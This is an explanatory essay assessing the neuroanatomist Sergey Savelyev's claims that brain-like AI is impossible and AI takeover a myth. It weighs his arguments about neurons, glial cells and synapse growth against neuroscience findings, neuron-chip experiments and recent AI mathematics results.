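# Sergey Savelyev's claim that true artificial intelligence is impossible and its threat a myth

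## Savelyev's work and how other scientists judge it

Sergey Savelyev, a Russian brain anatomist at the Institute of Human Morphology in Moscow, argues that nobody can build a machine that thinks as a human brain does. He also argues that an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and gain power over people, is a myth.

Savelyev uses "true artificial intelligence" to mean a machine that thinks the way a human brain does, which is narrower than what most engineers mean by AI. A program can write software or prove theorems by methods no brain uses, and this would not refute his claim that true AI is impossible. It might refute his claim that the threat is a myth, since a machine could presumably be dangerous without resembling a brain.

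### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and passes them on. It has a cell body, several short branches called dendrites, which mostly take signals in, and usually one long branch called the axon, which carries them away. A synapse is the contact through which one neuron passes a signal to another. At most synapses, an electrical pulse arriving down the axon releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more likely or less likely to fire its own pulse. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over a lifetime, and most neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of these changes.

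Glial cells feed, insulate and protect the brain's neurons. Savelyev emphasizes these cells, which get little attention in popular accounts of the brain, because part of his case against brain-like AI starts from what a living neuron needs.

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. If a unit receives 2 and 3 through connections with weights of 0.5 and −0.1, it computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.7. Under one common rule, a unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so this unit passes on 0.7. During training, the program compares the network's final output with the desired output, works out which way each weight should move to shrink the error, and moves every weight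 a little. It repeats this a very large number of times.

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an artificial neural network trained on large amounts of text. It first learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it, and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

The people who devised the first artificial neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s took the idea from neurons, and a weight does roughly what the strength of a synapse does. Otherwise, the resemblance is limited. In most networks, the designers fix the connections and only the weights change. The networks have no blood supply or equivalent of glial cells, and their units don't grow new branches. Savelyev and his opponents disagree about whether these differences matter for thinking.

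### Embryos, atlases and a mammoth

Savelyev is a biologist by training. He was born in Moscow in 1959, graduated from the biology and chemistry faculty of a teacher-training institute there, and worked at the Brain Institute of the USSR Academy of Medical Sciences. He has been at the Institute of Human Morphology since 1984. He is a professor and holds a doctorate in biological sciences, the higher of Russia's two research degrees.

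Much of his specialist work concerns how the brain forms before birth and how the process goes wrong. He has studied neurulation, the stage at which a flat sheet of cells folds into the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord, and has tried to identify the days on which a disturbance leads to a particular malformation. In 2002 he published a monograph on the stages of human brain development, with his own photographs of whole embryos from the first days after implantation.

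The entry on Savelyev at the reference site encyclopedia.pub is flattering, and its superlatives should be treated with caution. According to the entry, he was the first to examine and photograph an 11-day human embryo, but the American researchers Arthur Hertig and John Rock described human embryos of about eleven and twelve days in 1941. He is also credited there with proving that mechanical interactions between cells, and not the genome, decide what each cell in the early vertebrate brain becomes. Embryologists already accept that an early cell's neighbors help determine its fate. Excluding the genome is too strong if he means it literally, since mice without a working copy of just one gene, Wnt1, fail to grow most of the midbrain.

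His standing as an anatomist has better support. He published a stereoscopic atlas of the human brain, which shows the structures in depth, in 1996 and a second large atlas in 2005. The first won him the Russian Academy of Medical Sciences' Shevkunenko prize for 2001, awarded for work in topographical anatomy and operative surgery, fields in which people would notice if the pictures were wrong.

He has also worked for many years in paleoneurology, the study of extinct animals' brains, mainly from the shape of the inside of their skulls. He studied the brains of dinosaurs and extinct meat-eating mammals with Alexander Lavrov and Vladimir Alifanov of Moscow's Paleontological Institute. In 2013 he headed a group from three Russian institutions that examined a mammoth's brain, and in 2014 the group produced a three-dimensional model of it. That year he also led Gecko-F4, an experiment on the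 research satellite Foton-M No. 4 that tested how near-weightlessness affects geckos' sexual behavior, adult bodies and embryonic development.

This work gives Savelyev authority on what brains look like and how they grow, but none of it is research on computing or on which features of a brain a thinking machine would have to copy.

### Cerebral sorting

Some of his proposals infer mental traits from brain anatomy. In 2009, according to encyclopedia.pub, he developed a method for detecting hidden signs of schizophrenia from the presence or absence of stones and empty cavities in the pineal gland (epiphysis). Such stones are common in healthy adults. Researchers would have to test such a method on patients and healthy people whose data were not used to develop it, to show that it can tell them apart.

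Cerebral sorting, the most ambitious of these ideas, is Savelyev's proposal to judge a person's abilities from a high-resolution scan of their brain structures. He devoted a book to it in 2016. He reasons that the cortex, seen under the microscope, divides into areas that differ in how their cells are arranged, that different areas take part in different activities, and that the size and structure of these areas vary a good deal from person to person. If a scanner could measure them in a living person, he argues, an examiner could tell what that person is likely to be good at.

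The first two steps draw on a real research tradition, and the Brain Institute where Savelyev worked was one of its centers. The problem is the last step. Anatomists map these areas by slicing and staining a brain after death. An ordinary hospital scanner shows detail down to about a millimeter, and a cubic millimeter of cortex holds tens of thousands of cells, which is why the proposal includes developing a better scanner. But a better scanner would only supply measurements, and someone would still have to show that they predict anything. The best-studied measurement, the volume of the whole brain, correlates with intelligence test scores at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The share of variation explained is the correlation squared, so even 0.3 leaves about 91% of the differences between people unexplained. Finer measurements may do better, but they would have to do far better before they could be used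 to sort people.

### *The Poverty of the Brain*

The wider public knows Savelyev from his lectures, interviews and popular books. The main book for his views on thinking is *The Poverty of the Brain* (Нищета мозга), first published in 2014 and revised several times since. Rayko Popov translated the 2023 Russian edition into Bulgarian as *Нищетата на мозъка* (Savelyev, 2023), which addresses readers who are not anatomists. Its twelve chapters run from the paradoxes of the brain through instincts, sex differences and the duality of consciousness to "the horrors of genius". Small pictures in the margins show what kind of passage follows, with a cook for the brain's dependence on food, an amorous couple for its sexual passions and a painter at an easel for talent.

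He says he wrote it because humanity is unaccountably narcissistic about its own mind. In his view, people believe the brain's powers are unlimited, when they are small and use a lot of energy. He divides the limits into two groups. The first comes from the physiology and inherited instincts of primates and applies to everybody. The second comes from the particular evolution of the human brain. He believes early human communities carried out a kind of artificial selection on their own members, favoring those who could share food and get along with non-relatives. In his account, this produced a brain fit for social life and unusually large variation between individuals. Cerebral sorting clearly grows out of this account of human evolution.

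The hypothesis is interesting, and others have also proposed that humans in some sense domesticated themselves. But Savelyev calls this the fastest and most brutal form of selection in the planet's biological history while saying it took a few million years. Breeders produced most modern kinds of dog in about two centuries. A few pages later he states that the brains of most of the world's population are in a state of eternal rest, but he gives no measurements to support this.

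Savelyev himself warns in the preface that the book offers only the most superficial answer to its questions, and that its reasoning is an extremely personal point of view that does not claim "universality and absolute reliability". The book shows what he thinks and why, but it cannot serve as evidence for a disputed claim in the way that a published experiment could. The warning applies to what he writes there about brains as much as to what he infers from it about machines.

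### The review and the mock prize

The best-known attack on his popular work concerns an earlier book, *The Origin of the Human Brain* (Возникновение мозга человека, 2010). Stanislav Drobyshevsky, an anthropologist and popular author on human evolution, wrote a detailed and scathing review of it with a science journalist for Antropogenez.ru, a Russian website about human origins. Drobyshevsky studies the fossils of human ancestors, so he is well placed to judge a book about how their brains changed. The dispute is about evolution, and errors about fossils have no bearing on whether a computer could think.

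In 2018 Savelyev was a finalist for VRAL, a mock prize for pseudoscience. The name is Russian for "he lied" and parodies the initials of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The winner becomes an "honorary academician" of an imaginary academy. Later accounts have given Savelyev that title or called him a "corresponding member", but he lost. Three days after the vote, Natalia Demina reported in the newspaper Troitsky Variant (trv-science.ru, 2018) that the winner was Oleg Epstein, the director of a company that makes homeopathic remedies. The other losing finalists were Evgeny Ponasenkov, who writes on history, and the farmer German Sterligov. Demina mentions no title for the losers. The corresponding member in her story is Epstein, who holds that rank in the real Academy.

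A jury of thirteen voted on October 6 in front of the audience at the Scientists Against Myths forum in Moscow. The jurors whose reasons trv-science.ru printed talked mostly about harm. One worried about medical students learning from textbooks that include homeopathy, and another said Epstein's firm had advertised its products as a substitute for vaccination against tick-borne encephalitis. Savelyev was unlikely to win by that standard for his odd opinions about brains, so his loss does little to show that the jurors approved of his work. Mikhail Gelfand, a deputy editor of the newspaper, said that the jurors from the humanities must have felt a strong temptation to vote for Savelyev, who "talks crap in the humanities as well". This is the only specific complaint about Savelyev in the report, and it doesn't concern AI.

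The prize often goes to qualified people for claims outside their field. Julia Korowski profiled earlier winners and finalists in *Antiheroes of Russian Science*. Irina Ermakova, the winner for 2016, wrote her dissertation on transplanting immature nerve tissue into the brain, but the jury chose her for her campaign against genetically modified food. Anatoly Fomenko, a finalist that year, is a mathematician and full member of the Russian Academy of Sciences who believes that most of recorded history is a falsification. Nobody thinks Fomenko's chronology refutes his mathematics, and Savelyev's atlases should likewise be judged separately from his other claims.

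His critics also form a fairly small circle. Drobyshevsky, who co-wrote the review, sat on the 2018 jury. In *Ученые скрывают?* (roughly, "Are Scientists Hiding Something?"), a book on scientific myths, Alexander Sokolov (2017), the editor of Antropogenez.ru, thanks Drobyshevsky for his teaching and editing. The review and the prize are therefore not wholly independent verdicts, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. Sokolov gives Savelyev no chapter in the book, and his working definition of pseudoscience, an imitation of scientific activity without real results, fits Savelyev awkwardly because his prize-winning brain atlas is a real result. The definition fits cerebral sorting better, at least until someone tests it.

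The review and the prize still matter a little for Savelyev's views on AI because they bear on how much to trust him. He generalizes freely, so readers have reason to look up claims about the brain that he makes without evidence. When he gives an argument, they can check it themselves. Some of his premises, such as what a neuron needs to stay alive, belong to his own field, where his word counts for something. But anatomy alone cannot establish his further premise that a machine would need the same things in order to think.

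## The argument that neurons cannot work without a living body

AI gets only a few words in the first chapter of *The Poverty of the Brain*, which is mostly about why brains tire, age and differ from each other. It comes up in a passage about replacing lost neurons. There Savelyev writes that searching for neurons that multiply, repairing brains with stem cells and creating AI all take minimal knowledge and "faith in miracles". The reasoning behind this runs through the whole chapter:

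1. Neurons have a high metabolism, meaning that they use a lot of food and oxygen, and they store almost none. If the blood stops, irreversible damage begins within about six or seven minutes.
2. The body's immune system treats the nervous system as foreign, like a splinter in a finger, so something has to keep the two apart.
3. Glial cells do both jobs. They carry supplies to the neurons and form the barrier, and each neuron has between 10 and 1,300 of them.
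4. This complex of cells needs a network of capillaries and a separate flow of cerebrospinal fluid, the clear, salty liquid in and around the brain.
5. No new neurons appear after birth.
6. Anyone who wants working neurons must therefore recreate the whole arrangement, so plans for "neuroelectronic" computers are abstract.

The last step is about machines that contain living neurons. It applies to ordinary computers only if thinking requires living neurons, and Savelyev doesn't argue for that in the chapter.

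### Glial cells, blood and fluid

Neurons do use a lot of energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses up to 20% of its baseline energy, according to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*. Savelyev adds that the brain's share of the body's oxygen can reach 38% during the hardest mental work. This is doubtful, since concentrating raises the whole brain's energy use by only a few percent, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

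His count of glial cells is further off. *Human astrocytes*, a review of one type of glial cell, gives about one glial cell per neuron in the whole human brain and 1.4 in the cortex. The ratio varies with depth. In three human brains, *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* found about five glial cells per neuron in the outermost layer of one cortical area and about one for every two neurons in the layer below. Even in the outermost layer, which contains few neurons, the ratio is well below ten.

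Estimates of total cell numbers also count against his claim. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the number of neurons in the human brain between 61 and 99 billion. At ten glial cells per neuron, the brain would have at least 610 billion of them, but *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives average glial cell counts of 27.9 billion for women and 38.9 billion for men in the neocortex, which is most of the cortex. The figure of 1,300 does make sense for a few neurons outside the brain. An axon running to the foot is about a meter long, and each insulating cell covers about a millimeter of it, so the axon needs roughly a thousand of these cells.

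Savelyev also calls glial cells the main component of the barrier between blood and brain. In mammals, the main component is the capillary wall, whose cells are tightly sealed together, and glial cells help maintain the seal. The brain is also less isolated from the immune system than he suggests, because it has immune cells of its own. But the danger he describes is real, since immune cells attack the insulation around axons in multiple sclerosis.

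Savelyev's least accurate number concerns cerebrospinal fluid. He says that all the water in the body passes through the choroid plexuses, the tissue that makes this fluid, in 5 to 12 hours. A man's body holds about 40 liters of water, so the plexuses would have to pass between 80 and 190 liters a day. The standard estimate is that they make about half a liter of fluid a day.

Despite these errors, Savelyev is right that a neuron in a living head needs glial cells, blood and fluid. But the errors are about the brain, the subject on which his training should make him most reliable.

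### New neurons in adults

Savelyev writes that after birth neurons only die. He blames the view that new ones form on a few animal studies and a religious faith in stem cells. He allows some exceptions, including the areas that control singing in birds and the hippocampus of rodents, where he says neurons keep forming for two or three months. In rodents, they actually keep forming throughout adult life, at a falling rate.

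For humans, the dispute is mainly about the dentate gyrus, a small part of the hippocampus, which helps form memories. One kind of evidence relies on radioactive carbon from nuclear weapons tests, which raised the amount in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. That amount has been falling since. A cell builds carbon into its DNA when it forms, so the carbon in a neuron's DNA gives its approximate date of birth. *Humanised Environmental Enrichment* summarizes the main study of this kind, in which Spalding and colleagues estimated that the hippocampus gains about 700 neurons a day. *Harnessing the stem cell potential in the human hippocampus*, which argues for new neurons, points out that the method found no such turnover in the cortex.

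More recent studies have looked for the cells that would have to produce new neurons. *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus* (2025) measured which genes were active in individual cell nuclei. The researchers trained a program to recognize the pattern of these parent cells in six children aged five or under, then searched for it in adults. They found it in nine people aged 20 to 78 but not in five others, according to The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains*. *Human hippocampal neurogenesis in adulthood, ageing and Alzheimer's disease* (February 2026) added an analysis of 355,997 nuclei, including those of neural stem cells and immature neurons.

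Skeptics have serious objections. The 2026 study had ten or fewer people in each group, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Shawn Sorrells, a neuroscientist at the University of Pittsburgh, told National Geographic that all the evidence is indirect, because nobody has watched a cell of one type turn into the next. Some of the neurons that look young may be old. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* argues that large-brained species rely more on neurons that stay dormant and mature late than on making new ones.

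The adult hippocampus now seems more likely to produce a few new neurons than none. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Depression Stalls Formation of New Brain Cells* (2026) describes Columbia researchers' finding that this production stalls in adults with major depression, and the researchers think it matters for mood. So Savelyev's flat denial is probably wrong, and his remark about religious faith is unfair to people who have done careful work. He is close to right about quantity, though, since 700 new neurons a day for fifty years would add up to about 13 million, or 0.01–0.02% of the brain's total.

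None of this is evidence against AI. If Savelyev is right, people think with brains that never gain new neurons, so a machine could presumably do without new ones too. His point is more relevant to repairing brains, but there the evidence has started to go against him. In a trial published in 2025, Viviane Tabar and colleagues transplanted cells grown from human stem cells into the brains of twelve people with Parkinson's disease. Scans at 18 months indicated that the grafts had survived, even though the patients had stopped taking immunosuppressants after a year. The researchers didn't have to build capillaries or a flow of fluid, because the patients' brains already had them.

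### Neurons that play Pong

Several groups have built the neuroelectronic systems that Savelyev calls abstract. One of the best known is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, described in the journal *Neuron* in 2022. They grew about 800,000 neurons on a chip with a fine grid of electrodes and connected the chip to a simple version of the video game Pong. The neurons came from mouse embryos in some cultures and from human stem cells in others.

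Electrodes in one region stimulated the neurons in a pattern that encoded the ball's position. The computer moved the paddle up or down according to activity in other regions. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a predictable pulse, and when it missed, the culture received four seconds of random stimulation. Kagan's team expected the neurons to shift toward activity that made their input more predictable, which meant hitting the ball. In 20-minute sessions, rallies were longer after the first five minutes than during them. Cultures without feedback didn't improve.

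The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Fuat Balcı and a large group of colleagues replied in the same journal that the results did not justify calling the neurons sentient or intelligent. The cultures improved only modestly and remained bad at Pong, which a few lines of ordinary code can play almost perfectly.

But Savelyev's argument is about whether such neurons can work at all, and these did. They had no capillaries or flow of cerebrospinal fluid, and got sugar and other nutrients from a warm liquid. They needed no barrier because a dish has no immune system to keep out. He is right about glial cells, which help neurons survive and form synapses, but such cultures usually contain them. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a machine that combines a chip of this kind with its own life support. The company says the machine can keep neurons alive for up to six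 months.

Savelyev's argument would be stronger if it were about scale. Oxygen soaks only a fraction of a millimeter into living tissue, so neurons can survive without capillaries only in a thin layer. When researchers grow balls of brain tissue from stem cells, the cells in the middle often die. The DishBrain cultures had roughly a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain, and they lacked the cortex's layers, its long-distance connections and a body to control. A living computer the size of a brain would need a substitute for capillaries, which is a hard engineering problem that nobody has solved.

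### Does intelligence need living cells?

Hardly any AI developers use living neurons, so even a proof that neurons can't survive on chips wouldn't apply to most of the field. To conclude that AI is impossible, Savelyev also has to assume that only living neurons can produce intelligence.

There is a decent case for this. Until recently, every example of intelligence was a living creature, and that may be more than a coincidence. An animal has to keep itself alive, so the things it thinks about, such as food and danger, matter to it. A program loses nothing by being wrong. On this view, it can process sentences about hunger without ever having been hungry, just as a simulated storm makes no one wet. The philosopher John Searle used that comparison against AI.

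Glial cells feed neurons, but they may also contribute to thought. In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported that mice with transplanted human glial cells learned several tasks faster than mice with transplanted mouse glial cells. If these supporting cells affect learning, it is hard to know in advance which parts of living tissue a copy of the brain could leave out.

The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a thought is defined by what causes it and how it affects other thoughts and behavior. Any material that can support those causes and effects will do. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, takes this view and says that the aim is to create something functionally equivalent to a brain, without recreating the brain itself. If glial cells change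 how signals travel, a functionalist would add that effect to the program, which still wouldn't need nutrients.

A simulated stomach doesn't digest food, but a simulation of someone adding 2 and 3 does produce 5, so the question is which of these thinking resembles more. Rapaport argues that a copy of something made of information can be the real thing, and he thinks cognition is made of information. This seems right for problem solving, because a correct proof is correct whatever produced it, and large language models, which contain no living cells, already prove theorems. It is much less clear for feeling and consciousness, and someone who thinks these are essential to intelligence can reasonably maintain that intelligence requires living tissue.

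Good performance therefore doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) pointed to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues answer yes. But Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people deny that models are intelligent even while accepting that they have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

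Savelyev could also rely on his definition of true AI. If thinking like a human brain includes using living cells, no silicon machine will ever qualify. But his claim would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about what machines will be able to do.

### An argument from mathematics

Other critics have tried to prove AI impossible without any premise about living tissue. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that mathematics rules out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at Buffalo. Their argument, slightly simplified, goes as follows:

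- The only way to build such an AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- This requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The brain and nervous system are a complex system, so nobody can build such an AI.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if, among other things, averages can't describe it without losing information and its behavior depends on more than its last step or two. Turbulent water is one of their simpler examples. They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine and think even a crow's general intelligence is out of reach. The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the same core argument.

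Rapaport objects that "nobody can" may mean either that nobody knows how or that the thing is logically impossible. Mathematicians have proofs of the second kind. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean logical impossibility, but by Rapaport's account they offer no such proof. They show that known methods fail, then cite the pessimism of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg about finding better ones.

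He also asks why a machine would need such a complete model, since people get by on partial and often mistaken pictures of the world. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, because nobody can model even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. They add that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence, a point close to Savelyev's argument, but the flow in the capillaries, at least, is slow and smooth.

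Their answer still leaves the first premise doubtful. Engineers train a large language model by adjusting its weights until the output improves, without starting from equations for a brain. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data for a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation, which looks much less plausible now than it did in 2023. Rapaport wrote in 2024 that these models don't really understand language, but he objects that nobody has shown that computation can't produce the abilities they lack.

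Landgrebe and Smith's argument also does little to support Savelyev's case against neuroelectronic computers. Kagan's team had no equations that predicted what 800,000 neurons would do, and didn't need any, because it used real neurons instead of simulating them.

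## The argument that creative thought needs new connections

In the first chapter of *The Poverty of the Brain*, Savelyev also says that a brain solves a creative problem by forming new connections between its neurons, and that nobody can speed up this growth at short notice. If he is right and computers can't do anything equivalent, they can only rearrange what they already have. This would be a more interesting argument against AI than the one about glial cells and blood, because it concerns what a brain does rather than what keeps it alive.

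### Synapses and stimulants

According to Savelyev, a neuron normally forms two or three synapses a day, whether the person is working or lying on a sofa. Old synapses disappear at the same time, and he considers this constant rebuilding the basis of memory and thought. Long mental effort sends more blood to the brain, and the extra energy can raise the rate to four or five a day.

Savelyev cites a 1925 article by the anatomist B. K. Gindtse as evidence that mental work improves the brain's blood supply. The article compared the brain of Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematics professor, with that of a former cabman. The cabman's neurons received 1.5 to 2 times less blood, and the surface area of the two men's blood vessels differed almost tenfold. But these figures don't measure synapses, and a comparison of two brains can't establish that mathematics caused the difference in blood supply,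 since a professor and a cabman presumably also differed in diet, wealth and health.

Savelyev thinks stimulants can't speed up the growth of new connections. He says they only make the brain run through its existing solutions faster, which reduces creative thinking to "chess combinatorics" and the brain to a "primitive computer". He also says it takes three or four days to recover from a day of real overstimulation, so a calm worker gets more done.

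In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave forty healthy volunteers stimulants or a placebo and asked them to pack a virtual bag with the most valuable items that fitted. The volunteers worked longer and tried more combinations on the drugs, but made worse choices. This gives some support to Savelyev's description of stimulants, but not to his explanation, because the experiment didn't look at synapses.

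The "primitive computer" in this passage is a person on stimulants, and Savelyev draws no conclusion from it about machines. An argument against AI would have to run something like this:

1. Creative solutions depend on new connections between neurons.
2. Without new connections, a brain can only run through existing solutions.
3. A computer can't form new connections or do anything equivalent.
4. What holds for brains in steps 1 and 2 also holds for computers.
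5. So a computer can only run through existing solutions.

Steps 1 and 2 are roughly Savelyev's, although he allows that a stimulated brain is as likely as a normal one to find something entirely new. Steps 3 and 4 are additions, and the argument fails without them.

### Checking the numbers

Savelyev calculates that a few extra synapses per cortical neuron come to about 23 billion extra contacts a day, which he calls an enormous creative potential. He doesn't specify how many "a few" is. Going from two or three synapses to four or five adds two per neuron, so 23 billion extra contacts would imply 11.5 billion neurons in the cortex.

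Published counts of cortical neurons are higher than Savelyev's. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues estimated about 16 billion in 2009, and Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men in 1997. If each neuron formed two extra synapses, these counts would give between 32 and 46 billion new contacts, which would support his argument more strongly than his own figure does.

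However, he calculates his total for the whole cortex, and three pages later he says that work increases blood flow only in the areas doing the work. If extra blood produces the extra synapses, most of the cortex wouldn't gain any. The total is also small compared with the number of existing synapses. Pakkenberg's group later estimated that the neocortex has about 150 trillion, or some 7,000 per neuron, so 23 billion more would add about 0.015%. Some neurons have far more than the average, up to 20,000 according to ПостНаука's *5 фактов о работе нервных клеток*, a popular Russian article.

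Savelyev's comparison of brainstormers with an idler is harder to defend. He says that ten office workers brainstorming for 5 hours form half as many new connections as one idler on a soft sofa in 50 hours. Both cases come to 50 brain-hours, so the totals would be equal if connections formed at a constant rate. By his own account, hard work doesn't slow their growth and may speed it up.

Savelyev therefore needs a further assumption. Two possibilities, neither of which he mentions, are a delay before growth begins and the effect of sleep. If each person lost the first 2.6 hours to a delay, the ten brainstormers would have 24 productive hours between them and the idler about 47, which is close to the ratio Savelyev wants. The idler also gets two nights of sleep, and in 2014 Guang Yang and colleagues found that mice formed more new connections after learning a task if they were allowed to sleep.

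Savelyev may still be right about brainstorming, though for a different reason. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, mainly because group members have to wait their turn to speak.

### How fast synapses really change

Nobody can watch individual synapses come and go in a living person's brain, and Savelyev gives no source for his rates. In mice, researchers can look through a small window in the skull at spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where many synapses form. Two groups did this and published very different results in *Nature* in 2002. Jaime Grutzendler and colleagues found that about 96% of spines in the adult visual cortex lasted a month. Joshua Trachtenberg and colleagues found that only about half did in the area that handles touch from the whiskers, while the rest lasted a few days or less.

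A neuron with 7,000 synapses that loses and replaces 4% of them a month forms about nine new ones a day. If half of its synapses lasted five days on average, it would need to form 700 new ones a day. Savelyev's figure of two or three a day is lower than both. Human synapses may well be more stable than those of mice, so this doesn't prove him wrong, but no measurement supports the confidence with which he states his figure.

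Growth does matter for learning, but it includes changes to existing connections as well as new ones. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues trained mice to balance on a turning rod, then used light to shrink both the spines that had formed during learning and the existing ones that had enlarged. The mice lost much of the skill. IBE-UNESCO's *Neuroplasticity*, an introduction for educators, describes most learning as making and strengthening connections. Existing connections can begin to strengthen within minutes.

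New synapses take longer to form. Graham Knott and colleagues reported in 2006 that new spines in adult mice often had no synapse at first, though those that lasted four days or more always had one. If human neurons are similar, many of the idler's new connections wouldn't be working by the end of his 50 hours. People can also solve unfamiliar puzzles in a minute. At Savelyev's normal rate, only about one neuron in 580 would form a synapse in that time, and that synapse would probably be too new to help.

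A reasonable reading is that the growth of connections over weeks and years builds a person's abilities, while a particular new idea comes mostly from new activity in existing connections. This reading is less certain than it sounds. Arshavsky (2021), in *Память: аксиоматика и факты* (roughly, "Memory: Axioms and Facts"), argues that much of what neuroscientists believe about memory, speech and abstract thought rests on assumptions made in advance, a criticism that applies to Savelyev's theory as much as to others.

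### Can a network grow connections?

Training an artificial neural network is usually like strengthening and weakening synapses without growing new ones. The unit in the earlier example received 2 and 3 through weights of 0.5 and −0.1 and computed 0.7. If the right answer was 1, the program changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the number that came through that connection. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight rises to 0.506 and the second to −0.091, and the unit now computes about 0.74. After many such steps it gets close to 1, still with the same two connections.

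In an artificial neural network, a connection with a weight of zero has no effect. If training moves that weight to 0.2, the result is the same as if a new connection had appeared. Designers often link every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so two layers of 1,000 units have a million possible connections from the start, and training determines which ones have an effect. The brain has to grow its wiring partly because it has no room to hold every possible connection.

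Software can also add connections, so step 3 of the argument is false. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, a method that begins with very small networks, adds units and connections by random mutation, and keeps the versions that perform best. RigL, which Utku Evci and colleagues at Google described in 2020, repeatedly deletes a network's weakest connections during training and adds others where they seem most likely to reduce the error. Developers of the largest models rarely use these methods, mainly because their chips work fastest on full, regular grids of numbers.

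A better objection is that companies normally freeze a large language model's weights when they release it, so working on a problem doesn't change them the way a week's work slightly changes a person's brain. The model can still build on its work by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. For each new text, it also calculates how strongly each fragment should affect the others, which works rather like a set of temporary connections. These disappear when the task ends unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it. This is a weakness in learning from experience, but it doesn't stop the model from finding something new during the task.

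Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's program in AI design at ITMO University in St. Petersburg, told RT in September 2026 that the neural networks behind AI's current successes have little in common with the brain, despite their name. He said other researchers do try to copy the brain, but their systems aren't widely used. He expects that even a project to digitize a fly's brain will teach people more about brains than about AI.

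Savelyev could accept all of this, since it supports his view that today's AI isn't brain-like. But it counts against the idea that a machine has to be brain-like to do well, because the successful networks are the ones that don't copy the brain. In *AI versus the human brain*, Stone (2024) divides AI researchers into technologists, who just want a system that solves a difficult problem, and scientists, who want one that could think like a human, and it is the scientists Savelyev is arguing against.

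Their differences from the brain probably do put large language models at a disadvantage. They train on trillions of words, while a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that. A more brain-like design might learn from less. But needing more examples does not mean that a model cannot produce anything new.

### Do machines only recombine?

"Chess combinatorics" resembles a well-known criticism of large language models. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called these models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models stitch language together according to probability, without understanding it.

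Whether this rules out new ideas depends on what counts as recombination. In one sense, every mathematical proof is a recombination, because each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, yet mathematicians are still considered creative. A computer also can't find a long proof just by listing the options. With ten choices at each of a hundred steps, there are 10 to the power of 100 sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the program needs a way to identify promising steps.

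A more useful test is whether experts in a field recognize the result as a combination of familiar tools. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved his conjecture about the answer. Experts mostly did recognize the tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that they were not new, although their use on this problem seemed to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model hadn't invented anything "fundamentally new". Quanta Magazine (2026) nevertheless called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, a kind of recombination that people count as creative when a mathematician does it.

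The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. A mistaken belief may also have slowed the search for a mathematical object that AI discovered later. According to Quanta Magazine, an influential 1996 paper had asserted that this object couldn't exist, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. In both cases, the existing literature suggested the wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only repeats what it has read.

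OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, is the best evidence against the recombination view. The conjecture is about coloring the points of a network in which each link has a rule that sets the color of one end for every color at the other. If some coloring obeys every rule, a computer can find it easily by picking a color for one point and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the task becomes extremely hard when a few rules must be broken. He proposed that, with enough colors, even if some coloring obeys 99% of the rules, finding one that obeys just 1% is as hard as a huge class of problems with no known fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

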